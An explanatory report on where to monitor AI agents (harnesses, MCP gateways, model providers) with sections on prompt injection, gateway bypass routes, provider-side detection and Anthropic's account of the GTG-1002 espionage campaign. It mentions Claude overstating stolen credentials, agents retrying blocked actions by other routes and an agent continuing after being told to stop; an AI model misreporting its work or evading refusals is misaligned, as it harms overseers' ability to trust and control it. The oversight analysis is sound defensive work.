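# Where to place oversight of AI agents: gateways, compute providers or per-deployment monitoring

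## Where can an AI agent be watched, and who stands at each point?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, with little human supervision. A tool is any program or service outside the model, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop, in which it makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan until it has finished or has to ask a person something.

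Since nobody approves each step, an organisation that uses agents needs another way to notice and stop harmful actions. Usually this is a monitor, which is a rule, a classifier or another AI model that reads an agent's activity and flags what looks wrong. A deployment is one agent, or a group of identical agents, that one operator sets up for one use, with its own tools and permissions. The monitor can sit inside each deployment or at a chokepoint, a point that the traffic of many deployments must pass. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the place where software enforces a rule determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block.

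### The path of one action

Suppose an employee asks an agent to file the receipt for a hotel stay, an errand borrowed from Anthropic's post. The employee's company is the deployer, the organisation that runs an agent and answers for its use. The request first reaches the harness, which is the software around the model that holds the instructions, calls the tools and feeds the results back. According to *ActPlane* (2026), the harness also mediates the agent's access to files and the network. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same loop:

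1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may ask for, a description of the environment and the employee's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it through an API, the interface that programs call. The prompt may travel by way of a gateway, a server through which an organisation routes its agents' calls to models or tools, and which can log, change or refuse them.
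3. The model provider's server adds a system message of its own, and the model generates a response. The chips that do this work belong to a compute provider, the company that supplies the chips and data centres on which models or agents run. Sometimes that is the model provider itself.
4. The response is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case a request to submit the claim to the expense system. Nothing has yet happened outside the model.
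5. The harness carries out the call, directly or through the gateway, and the expense system accepts or rejects the claim.
6. The result goes back to the harness, which appends it to the prompt and queries the model again. If the room cost more than the nightly cap, the model may next ask for the expense policy.

The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call. According to Bolin, a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls before that. The ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results is its trace. Codex sends the conversation so far with every new request, so the model provider receives the results even of tools it does not run. The provider may not keep them, because some customers have zero data retention, an agreement that it does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. OpenAI designed Codex to resend the history partly to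 support those customers.

The natural place to check an agent's action is between the request and its execution. The model only proposes the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) explains that the harness determines the conditions under which the proposal takes effect. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) calls the boundary between agents and tools the most important point of control, and puts a gateway between agents and their tool servers, between agents and other agents and, optionally, between agents and models. A company whose agents "go through the gateway" may therefore be logging their tool calls, their model calls or both.

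| Point on the path | Who controls it | What passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The deployer, or a vendor if the deployer bought the agent | The user's request, the instructions, tool calls and results |
| Gateway | The deployer | Whichever calls the deployer routes through it |
| Model API | The model provider | Prompts and responses, for many customers |
| Data centre | The compute provider | The computing work and its network traffic |
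| Tool | The tool's provider | Calls to that one tool, and its replies |

Some actions skip part of this path. Codex can use a web search supplied by the model provider's API, and that search need not cross a gateway that carries only tool calls. Users can also connect their own tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside software. Codex does not confine those tools to its sandbox, the restricted area where it runs commands, so they must enforce their own limits.

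### An invented firm with three routes

The employee's firm is a running example. The firm and its numbers are invented, with the numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The firm has 400 agents. Counting each tool call as one action, they take 1,000,000 actions a day, or an average of 2,500 each.

- 800,000 actions (80%) pass through the firm's gateway.
- 150,000 (15%) happen inside purchased software, for instance a customer-service product whose vendor runs the harness and buys access to the model itself.
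- 50,000 (5%) come from agents that staff run on their own computers. Codex can work this way: it runs on the user's machine, and the user can point it at any compatible model API.

According to *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), code on the agent's side cannot get around a gateway if the network sends all tool traffic through it. The firm can arrange this on its own servers but not on the vendor's network, and its power to do so on staff computers depends on how tightly it manages them. The gateway's 80% coverage therefore depends on who controls each network, and a better gateway would not raise it.

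Visibility is the share of harmful agent actions that a monitoring arrangement observes, and coverage is the share that it detects as harmful. If harmful actions were spread evenly over the firm's traffic, a monitor at the gateway would have 80% visibility. If it detected half of the harmful actions it observed, its coverage would be 40%.

### Seeing, judging and stopping

Oversight requires three things: data on the agent's actions, a person or program to judge whether an action is acceptable, and somebody able to stop it. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, similarly divide oversight into logging, detecting and reviewing, and find separate problems in each. In their example of a bank whose agents take on new clients, data on the agents' actions is spread across several companies that do not share it, and whoever reviews a flagged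 decision needs to know the field well enough to tell whether it is defensible or discriminatory.

Different parties can easily end up doing these jobs. With the hotel receipt, the model provider receives the whole exchange, the finance department knows whether the trip was genuine, and the expense system can refuse the claim.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address, and the agent takes the line for an instruction and proposes an email. A check placed beside the model receives the tool's name and the recipient, but it can't detect that the recipient came from an invitation unless other software supplies that fact. A gateway in front of the email service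 receives a valid credential and an outside address, so it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through. A check in the harness, with a record of where each piece of text came from, can refuse this email and still allow one that the user wanted. If a call bypasses the harness, only the email service can refuse it.

Surapani and colleagues draw a general rule from this that checks closer to the model can use more of the task's context but have less power to enforce, and the reverse holds near the resource. The trace is an illustration, not an experiment, but I don't expect an experiment to overturn the rule, because it follows from which data reaches which point.

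Oversight also depends on when a check runs. A blocking check must finish before the action goes ahead. An after-the-fact check works on a copy of the activity, so it adds no delay but cannot prevent the action. Surapani and colleagues accept that logs read afterwards are useful for audits, but such logs come too late for anything irreversible, such as emailing salary details to a stranger. A system with blocking checks also needs a rule for when the monitor is down. It can fail open, which lets actions through unchecked, or fail closed, which stops them. The gateway design in *AARM* fails closed, so tool calls fail if the gateway is unavailable.

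### Four things to catch

The user may be the one misusing the agent. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, warn that capable agents could carry out a harmful project from start to finish for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. A more ordinary case at the example firm would be a clerk who has an agent collect colleagues' home addresses. The agent works as designed and its credentials are valid, so the best evidence of misuse is often the request itself.

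In other cases the user is innocent and an outsider hijacks the agent by hiding malicious instructions in content it has to process, like the line in the calendar invitation. This is usually called prompt injection. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 2025 case in which text hidden in a web page directed Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, to a user's banking site to extract login details. The user's request contains no sign of such an attack, so a monitor needs to see the tool results or the actions that follow them.

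An agent can also exceed its authority without anyone intending harm. It may misread what the user wants, or its harness may grant it broader credentials than the task requires. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. These cases can be hard to judge one call at a time. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, where policy forbids neither step alone. To identify the pair as a violation, a monitor needs the sequence and some statement of the agent's assigned task. The deployer is most likely to have both.

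Some patterns are visible only across many agents. Chan and colleagues observe that one agent moving money quickly between accounts may be unremarkable, but vast numbers doing so at once could overload a system or crash a market. Collusion on prices also requires more than one agent. Chan and colleagues add that agents built on the same model could share its weaknesses. This has become a practical concern. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A monitor confined to one deployment is unlikely to find these patterns, which is the clearest argument for watching at a chokepoint.

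### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of the discussion about placement goes back to the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues. They use "visibility" more broadly than the sense above, to mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. Their "deployer" also includes companies such as OpenAI that serve the underlying model to users, which this report calls model providers. They begin with agents that a deployer runs, because those agents' inputs and outputs already pass through the deployer's systems, and propose three measures.

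An agent identifier lets other parties know that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It might be a watermark on an image or a simple header on a request to a bank's API. It can also carry an agent card, with details such as the agent's permissions, safety test results and the people responsible for it. A bank could then refuse agents that lack certain guarantees, and an investigator could trace a fraudulent transfer back to a deployer.

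Real-time monitoring flags problematic behaviour as it happens and may pause an action until the user confirms it, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Chan and colleagues think it suits breaches of clear rules, such as exceeding a spending cap, using a forbidden tool or leaking sensitive data, because the decision has to be immediate. It does not require anyone to store the activity, so it is compatible in principle with zero data retention. By 2024, some cloud companies were offering customers a service without logs, provided real-time abuse monitoring stayed on.

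Activity logs help identify harm that becomes recognisable only later. The paper's example is an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over a long period. Any single decision may look fine, and a bias may emerge only when someone examines many of them together. More detailed logs are more useful for this, but they cost more and reveal more about the agents' users. Chan and colleagues therefore want the amount of data collected to rise with the risk of the activity. They do not recommend adopting the measures immediately.

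Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined do not, by default, tell users or third parties that they are AI, so even the simplest identifier is often missing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, draws on three expert workshops and 87 papers. It describes best practices for monitoring as still at an early stage, identifies logging across distributed infrastructure as a challenge, and lists who should monitor as an open question.

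All three measures are harder when use is decentralised, with no deployer between the user and the agent. A user can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run an agent without the model's developer, on rented computing or a machine at home. A user can also combine parts from several companies, none of which sees everything the agent does. Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers could notice very large deployments, and that tool providers could demand an identifier before granting access. Otherwise, users have to carry out the measures themselves. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan notes that some users will not bother, and that self-monitoring does nothing against a user who intends harm.

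The example firm falls on both sides of this division. It is the deployer for the 800,000 actions at its gateway and has the access that Chan and colleagues assume. For the 150,000 actions in purchased software, the vendor has most of that access. The 50,000 actions on staff computers vary. An agent that calls a commercial model still sends its prompts to a model provider, but if an engineer runs an open-weight model on a laptop, the only outside parties on the path are those running the tools that the agent calls.

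## What can a gateway see and stop?

The example firm sends 800,000 of its 1,000,000 daily actions through a gateway. How much the firm can learn from that traffic depends on which connection the gateway sits on. A model gateway carries prompts and responses between agents and models. A tool gateway carries tool calls and their results between agents and tools. Some products do both, but each connection carries information the other lacks.

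In the hotel receipt example, a model gateway receives the employee's request and the model's proposal to submit a claim, and it can withhold the proposal before the harness acts on it. If it lets the proposal through, it can't confirm that the harness submitted that claim. A tool gateway receives the claim itself at the last point before the expense system, but usually doesn't receive the request that led to it.

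### The Model Context Protocol

A company could always put a gateway in front of one tool, but covering all of its tools was harder. *Governed MCP* (2026) recounts that each agent framework used to define its own tool interface, so tool authors had to write an adapter for each one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives frameworks and tools a common format. Tools sit behind an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of its tools with a description of each and the inputs it accepts. An MCP client in the harness fetches the list and passes it to the model. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the server a call with the tool's name and inputs. Calls take the same form whichever framework they come from, so one gateway can read them all.

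*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes MCP as the de facto standard for communication among AI services. It also notes that authorization is optional in the protocol and that many implementations log little or nothing. A gateway can add authorization and logging, although the NSA warns that security proxies able to inspect MCP traffic "remain limited and are still maturing" and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

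The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is still changing in ways that affect gateways. Operators of remote MCP servers used to need deep packet inspection at the gateway, which means opening each message to read its contents. The project announced that its revision of 28 July 2026 removes that need (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This makes routing calls simpler, but a gateway that checks what a call contains must still open it. *The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that the project's roadmap lists audit trails and gateway behaviour among the gaps for business users, and that the maintainers plan to fill them through extensions instead of the core protocol. For now, a buyer can't assume that two MCP gateways perform the same checks.

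### One tool call through a gateway

Suppose the firm's expense system sits behind an MCP server, and the agent's call to submit the hotel claim has just reached the tool gateway.

The gateway first checks who is calling. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends that organisations give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a registry of these identities and refuse any agent that is not in it. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, lists the guidance as the joint work of six agencies from five countries. Organisations are often less strict in practice. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes organisations in which everybody shares a single access token. The log then records all actions under one identity, and the gateway can't distinguish the expense agent from the firm's 399 others.

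The gateway then looks up whether this agent, acting for this employee, has permission to submit claims. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* says that a model's request never counts as authorization, so the server or gateway has to decide whether to allow it. The Australian Signals Directorate says the check should run on every request. In its example, a support agent gets broad permissions at start-up and keeps relying on them after an attacker has compromised one of its components.

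When a gateway grants permission tool by tool, its control is only as precise as the tools are. GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, some of which delete files, and a gateway can hide those from an agent that only needs to read. Snowflake's official server, however, has a tool that accepts any database query. An agent with permission to use it can run any query its database account allows, unless the gateway also analyses the query. Errico and colleagues would replace such a tool with narrow ones, like one that returns the revenue for a given month.

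The gateway then inspects the content of the call. It can check that the amount is a number and the date is a date, and scan the text for passwords, card numbers or personal data. Depending on the firm's policy, it redacts what it finds, blocks the call, or lets the call through and alerts the security team. These checks would catch an employee's card number in the comments field, but not a claim for a trip that never took place, because every field in that claim would be valid.

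A gateway can limit the rate of an agent's calls and its total spending. If the gateway capped each agent at 10,000 calls a day, four times the firm's average, an agent stuck in a loop at ten calls a second would reach the cap in about 17 minutes. A cap of 100 calls a minute would stop it after ten seconds. Call counts are a crude measure, though, because one call can set off actions in several other services. Spending on models is easier to limit at a model gateway, which can count tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Many organisations would struggle to enforce a spending limit today. A survey by the consultancy KPMG, *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), found that only 26% could see in real time what running AI at scale was costing them.

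If the call passes, the gateway logs it. The NSA recommends recording the exact inputs and the identities involved. Errico and colleagues also want the user's original prompt, the tool's full response and any available reasoning from the agent. A tool gateway has the prompt and the reasoning only if the harness attaches them. Otherwise, a complete record requires joining the gateway's log to one from the harness or the model gateway, preferably by a shared session number.

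The gateway forwards the call to the MCP server, which passes it to the expense system. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), the systems behind an MCP server authenticate only the server and have no information about which agent made the request or why. The expense system's records may therefore show only that the MCP server filed a claim. In that case, the gateway's log is the firm's best evidence of which agent filed it.

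Finally, the gateway inspects the reply. It can remove personal data the agent does not need, mask passwords, and look for text that resembles an instruction to the agent. This step matters most for defending against prompt injection, and it is among the hardest to get right because a hidden instruction may look like ordinary business correspondence.

When the gateway refuses a call, Errico and colleagues want it to return an explicit "tool unavailable" message and notify the user, so that nobody mistakes a blocked action for a completed one. Agents often respond to a refusal by trying another way to finish the task, so a series of refusals is worth reviewing even if the gateway stopped every call.

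### Five kinds of control in one place

The steps above draw heavily on the architecture that Errico and colleagues propose, in which all MCP traffic flows through one centrally managed gateway. The gateway becomes the single enforcement point for five kinds of control:

- authentication and authorization, preferably with each user's own credentials
- provenance tracking, meaning a tamper-evident record that links each action to a user, a tool and the data involved
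- isolation, with MCP servers running in containers that have restricted access to files and networks
- policy enforcement on live traffic, such as scans for sensitive data and alerts on unusual behaviour
- central governance, including a private registry of approved servers and control over their updates

The main attraction of a gateway is consistency. Security staff write a rule once, and it applies to every agent behind the gateway, whoever built the agent. Ordinary users no longer have to judge whether an MCP server they found online is trustworthy. The gateway also builds up a record of normal behaviour for each role, so a burst of downloads at night would stand out.

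The authors work at Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, which all sell security or compliance products, but they are fairly open about the drawbacks. A gateway adds delay to each call, can become a single point of failure, and needs staff to run it like any other critical service. They give no benchmarks of enforcement overhead. One of their design objectives is that users notice no extra delay, but they don't test this.

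In their list, Errico and colleagues also credit the gateway with more than it can do alone. It can refuse to forward calls to a server outside a container, but somebody still has to build and maintain the containers. The paper also claims that users cannot bypass the controls, but this holds only if agents have no other route to their tools. To ensure that, Errico and colleagues would ban most MCP servers from users' own machines, which is a much larger change for a company than installing a gateway.

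### How much difference a gateway's design makes

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the first measurements. The researchers compared seven MCP gateways, each in its default configuration, on 450 simulated tasks in customer management, finance and travel. A third of the tasks were ordinary, a third contained a malicious instruction in the user's prompt, and a third contained one in a tool or in content that the agent retrieved. The researchers checked the final state of the simulated environment to see whether the agent had completed the task or carried out the attack.

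Four of the gateways give the agent the full list of tools at the start, and the other three make it search for the tools it needs. With GPT-5.4, the two designs performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks (87.2% and 85.1%), but attacks through tools or retrieved content succeeded 47.2% of the time with the full list and 30.9% with search.

Almost all of this difference came from malicious instructions inside tools. An agent that searches for tools loads fewer of them, so it is less likely to read the malicious one. The design made no clear difference to attacks through retrieved content, and attacks through the user's prompt succeeded about 44% of the time with either design. Zheng and colleagues explain that a gateway controls which tools enter the agent's context, while the prompt and the content of the environment come from elsewhere.

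With GPT-5.1, a weaker model, in the same harness, average success on ordinary tasks fell from 75.3% with the full list to 47.5% with search. One gateway's low rate of successful attacks was misleading because its agents failed at most tasks, including the attacker's.

These results come from a single run per setting, so small differences between products mean little. They also concern how gateways present tools, and don't show how well a carefully configured filter on replies would work. Still, a firm that installs one of these gateways and keeps the default settings should expect many injected instructions to succeed.

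### What does not reach the gateway

An agent can do a lot of work without calling a tool through the gateway. Coding agents write programs and run them in a sandbox, where one short script may open thousands of files. Many agents keep a memory, often a set of files or a small database, which the harness reads directly. The model also reasons before it proposes an action, and some model providers return only a summary of that reasoning or withhold it entirely.

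| What happens | At a model gateway | At a tool gateway |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes a request | Visible in the prompt | Missing, unless the harness attaches it |
| The model proposes a tool call | Visible | Missing until the harness sends the call |
| The harness sends the call | Inferred from the next prompt | Visible |
| The tool replies | Visible if the harness passes the reply to the model | Visible |
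| The agent reads its local memory | Text visible if it enters the prompt, often without its origin | Missing |
| Code runs in a sandbox | The code that the model wrote, and any output returned to it | Only calls that the code makes through the gateway |
| The model reasons privately | Only what the provider returns | Missing |

A firm with both gateways would fill many of these gaps, but not all. If a script deletes a folder and prints "done", a model gateway may record the script and the word "done" but no direct evidence of the deletion. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may act outside the monitoring boundary. It recommends monitoring memory, internal reasoning and other internal processes as well as inputs and outputs, which a gateway can't do alone.

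Purchased software runs on the vendor's network, so the firm's gateway receives a call only when the product connects to one of the firm's own systems, such as its customer database, and only if the firm has routed that connection through the gateway. Agents on staff computers also bypass the gateway, because the firm never connected them to it or doesn't know they exist.

### Agents missing from the inventory

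A gateway's log lists only the agents that use the gateway, so it is a poor way to find the ones that don't. If all 400 of the firm's agents were equally busy, the log would contain 320 of them. A dashboard could then show that every known agent complies with policy while omitting the other 80.

Companies lose track of agents partly because connecting one to company systems no longer takes an engineer. Errico and colleagues give the example of a product manager who links an agent to the company's data warehouse, email and customer-support system for everyday work. In the past, a developer would have built each connection, and a colleague might have reviewed it. Agents also arrive as features of software the company already owns, and some start further agents to handle part of a task. An inventory of agents may therefore be out of date within a couple of months, even if nobody has broken a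 rule.

Most of the figures on this problem come from companies that sell a remedy for it:

- Larridin, which sells software for measuring the use of AI, surveyed more than 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Only 38% had a complete inventory of their AI applications, a category broader than agents.
- Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 people for the software vendor AvePoint, found that 17.6% of organisations did not know whether employees were using unsanctioned generative AI tools, up from 6.3% in 2025.
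- Çıtak (2026), in *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems*, takes that 16% from a report by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, which sells identity management. In the same report, 71% of organisations used AI tools that access core business systems.

Estimates of how many organisations use agents vary just as much. Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl* reports 96%, from a survey of 1,879 IT leaders that the software vendor OutSystems commissioned, while KPMG puts deployment above 50%. The gap is probably due largely to differences in what each survey counted as using an agent. None of these figures measures how much agent traffic passes through a gateway. The official guidance gives no percentages either, but it treats the missing inventory as a real problem. The NSA tells organisations to list every MCP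 agent and tool with its version and known weaknesses, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants them to compare the registry periodically with the agents that are actually running.

That comparison needs evidence from outside the gateway. The NSA recommends regularly scanning the company's network for MCP servers that are unauthorised, out of date or accessible without a login. The scans must be repeated because a server can change the port it listens on. Bills from model providers and records of which applications have access to company accounts can reveal other agents, including some inside purchased software that a network scan would never find.

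### Making the route compulsory

Once the firm knows where its agents run, it can close the routes that bypass the gateway. On its own servers, the simplest rule is to block all outgoing connections from agents except those to the gateway. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy for outside connections, with a list of the addresses that MCP systems may contact and the methods they may use. These controls stop an agent from connecting directly to an unlisted tool, whether the agent acted on a hidden instruction or a developer forgot to configure it.

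Such rules work less well on staff computers. MCP lets a harness start a server as a program on the same machine and exchange messages with it directly, so those calls never cross the network. A firewall can stop the program from sending a file to a stranger, but not from deleting the file. To control these servers, the firm has to manage the computers, for instance by blocking installation from public catalogues or installing a local proxy that reports to the central gateway.

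The NSA prefers local MCP servers for private data because they reduce the risk of a leak, while Errico and colleagues want nearly all servers on central infrastructure where security staff can watch them. The two recommendations are compatible if "local" means the company's own data centre. If it means an employee's laptop, the firm would keep the data close but be able to monitor less through the gateway.

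A firm can also control agents through credentials, wherever the agents run. If only the gateway holds the password to the expense system, an agent that bypasses the gateway can't log in. The same restriction applies to an outside vendor's product when it needs the firm's data. It doesn't cover actions that stay inside the product, for which the firm depends on whatever logs its contract entitles it to. It also doesn't help if an agent works through an employee's browser, because the agent then has the employee's login and the expense system may not be able to distinguish the agent from the employee.

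## What can the provider of the model see across its customers?

Much of the activity that bypasses the example firm's gateway still reaches a model provider, because the purchased software and many of the agents on staff computers use hosted models, which run on servers that the provider controls. The provider's API is a chokepoint because every prompt, output and tool request passes through it, whichever harness or gateway the customer uses.

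The provider receives the same kind of traffic from all its other customers. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the widely used agents rely on three model families, so three companies could notice patterns across most of those agents. The firm's gateway can show that one agent behaves differently from the other 319 behind it, but not that agents at a dozen other firms started doing the same thing that morning.

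A model provider can also read data that never reaches a gateway. It has the model's full reasoning, even if it returns only a summary to the customer, and it can measure the model's internal activity as it runs. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, OpenAI does this with activation probes, lightweight classifiers that check for worrying patterns in that activity.

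Finally, the provider is independent of the deployer, which matters when the deployer is doing the harm. The provider is often the first outside party that both has evidence of the harm and can refuse to serve the deployer.

### From one request to a closed account

Provider-side detection starts with a classifier that scores each request as it arrives, and often the response too. Under *Covered Models*, its policy for its most capable models, Anthropic applies real-time classifiers to all traffic, including that of customers whose data it doesn't keep. A classifier can also block requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic can block requests to Fable 5 on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and send them to another model.

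A classifier that reads one exchange at a time will miss harm that builds up over a session, so the provider needs to review the session as a whole. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that does this, which the company runs mainly on its own internal traffic. According to NDTV Profit, activation probes flag anything that might be a concern, which produces some false alarms. A second model then checks the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool calls for deception or unauthorised actions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the available transcripts, reconstructs the sequence of events and may run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

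OpenAI skips the probes for its internal coding agents and has the second model review them at the end of every turn. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so this review may come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI is moving towards checking these agents at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. This can catch some of what the probes missed and could help OpenAI estimate the total. If the second model found 10 harmful sessions in the sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had let through about 200, provided the second model missed few itself. But customers' sessions are harder to review than internal ones, because OpenAI knows what it assigned its own agents to do.

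The provider can then link sessions and accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave at a briefing. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from an engineer doing ordinary work, but together they may point to an attack. Similarly, each request made with stolen credentials can look normal, and the sign of theft is a change from how the owner uses the account.

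If the evidence is strong enough, the provider suspends the account. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts, roughly 15 a week, that its automated safeguards or investigators had identified as involved in cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted up to August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and influence operations. Both sources include only misuse that Anthropic caught, so calculating the share it catches would also require an estimate of what it missed.

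Suspending an account can cut off companies that had no part in the misuse. If someone misuses the customer-service product that the example firm buys, and the model provider closes the vendor's account in response, the product will stop working at the firm and at every other company that uses it. Closing the account also doesn't reverse a payment that an agent has already made or take back a password it has obtained.

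### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and traced it to a group it named GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

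The activity was eventually detected because it was sustained. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, so a classifier reading single requests would have had little evidence of misuse. Speed was a weaker clue than it first appeared. Anthropic originally wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second at the peak, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. No human hacker could keep up that pace, but the example firm's agents together average nearly 12 actions a second in normal operation.

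Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began, so the delay before detection isn't public. That delay would be the most useful figure for comparing a model provider with a monitor inside a deployment. Anthropic does report that some sessions kept their context over several days, and that the attackers avoided detection for long enough to launch their campaign.

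Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used, so it had no direct view of what the group did by hand or with other companies' models. Even the record of Claude's work was unreliable, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Investigators who read only the transcripts could therefore have counted intrusions that never happened. Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams its access to compromised systems, which banning Claude accounts would not have cut off.

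This is Anthropic's account of its own performance, so some caution is in order. Still, it's hard to think of another party that could have connected the targets, because the attackers had no reason to monitor themselves and each target could see only the traffic that reached its own systems.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

A provider that discarded every prompt after processing it would find it very difficult to reconstruct a campaign like this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by April 2026 the company had completed an internal report on how a different retention policy could improve its safeguards. On 9 June 2026 it began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, starting with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos 5 is available only to approved partners.

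The rule applies wherever customers use these models, including through a cloud company. Forrester notes that the rule overrode earlier agreements on zero data retention. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocked requests to both models unless the customer allowed data sharing with Anthropic. The rule did not affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their data. Less capable models kept their existing terms, and Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic also exempted the latest version of its Opus model.

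Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the retention rule by saying that state espionage and data extortion may become apparent only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

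Many large customers accepted this reasoning and still found the models difficult to use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists their objections. One was to storage, since a bank that lets another company hold sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, revise its contracts and satisfy internal rules on security and audits. Another was to Anthropic employees reading the data. Strict rules govern access to privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, and customers already have staff with the training and clearance to review them. An Anthropic employee usually doesn't have that clearance, however good the access log is. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, makes it awkward for a company to approve retention by a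 provider.

In an August 2026 risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. It also predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could damage its business if competitors didn't follow.

The choice of 30 days is harder to defend than the principle of storing data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues for storing data for a meaningful period, but not for 30 days specifically. The GTG-1002 case doesn't settle whether 30 days is the right length, since nobody outside the investigation knows how far back the relevant prompts went.

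### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that the most serious risks may be apparent only over several interactions. Its examples include people who coordinate across accounts and an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. It disagrees that the provider has to hold the data, and describes a different arrangement:

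1. The customer's prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, OpenAI receives a signal with the category and severity of the problem. The customer receives the full alert.
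4. OpenAI decides whether to take action. Its staff can't open the content, but the customer can investigate and may share material with OpenAI to appeal against a decision.

OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report them. The system is for eligible business and API customers, and Axios reports that it doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

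Under zero data retention, OpenAI thus keeps no prompts or responses, though the customer may have to. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. He thinks the two companies disagree about who should hold the evidence: Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI would hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He considers OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible but expects it to be hard to verify.

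Customers have little to verify it with so far. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September 2026, when the rollout was due to start. It doesn't appear to have published the paper by late November, and it's unclear how far the rollout has progressed. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reported on 24 November that OpenAI was offering zero data retention to eligible users of its most advanced models. OpenAI was also alpha-testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its systems process them.

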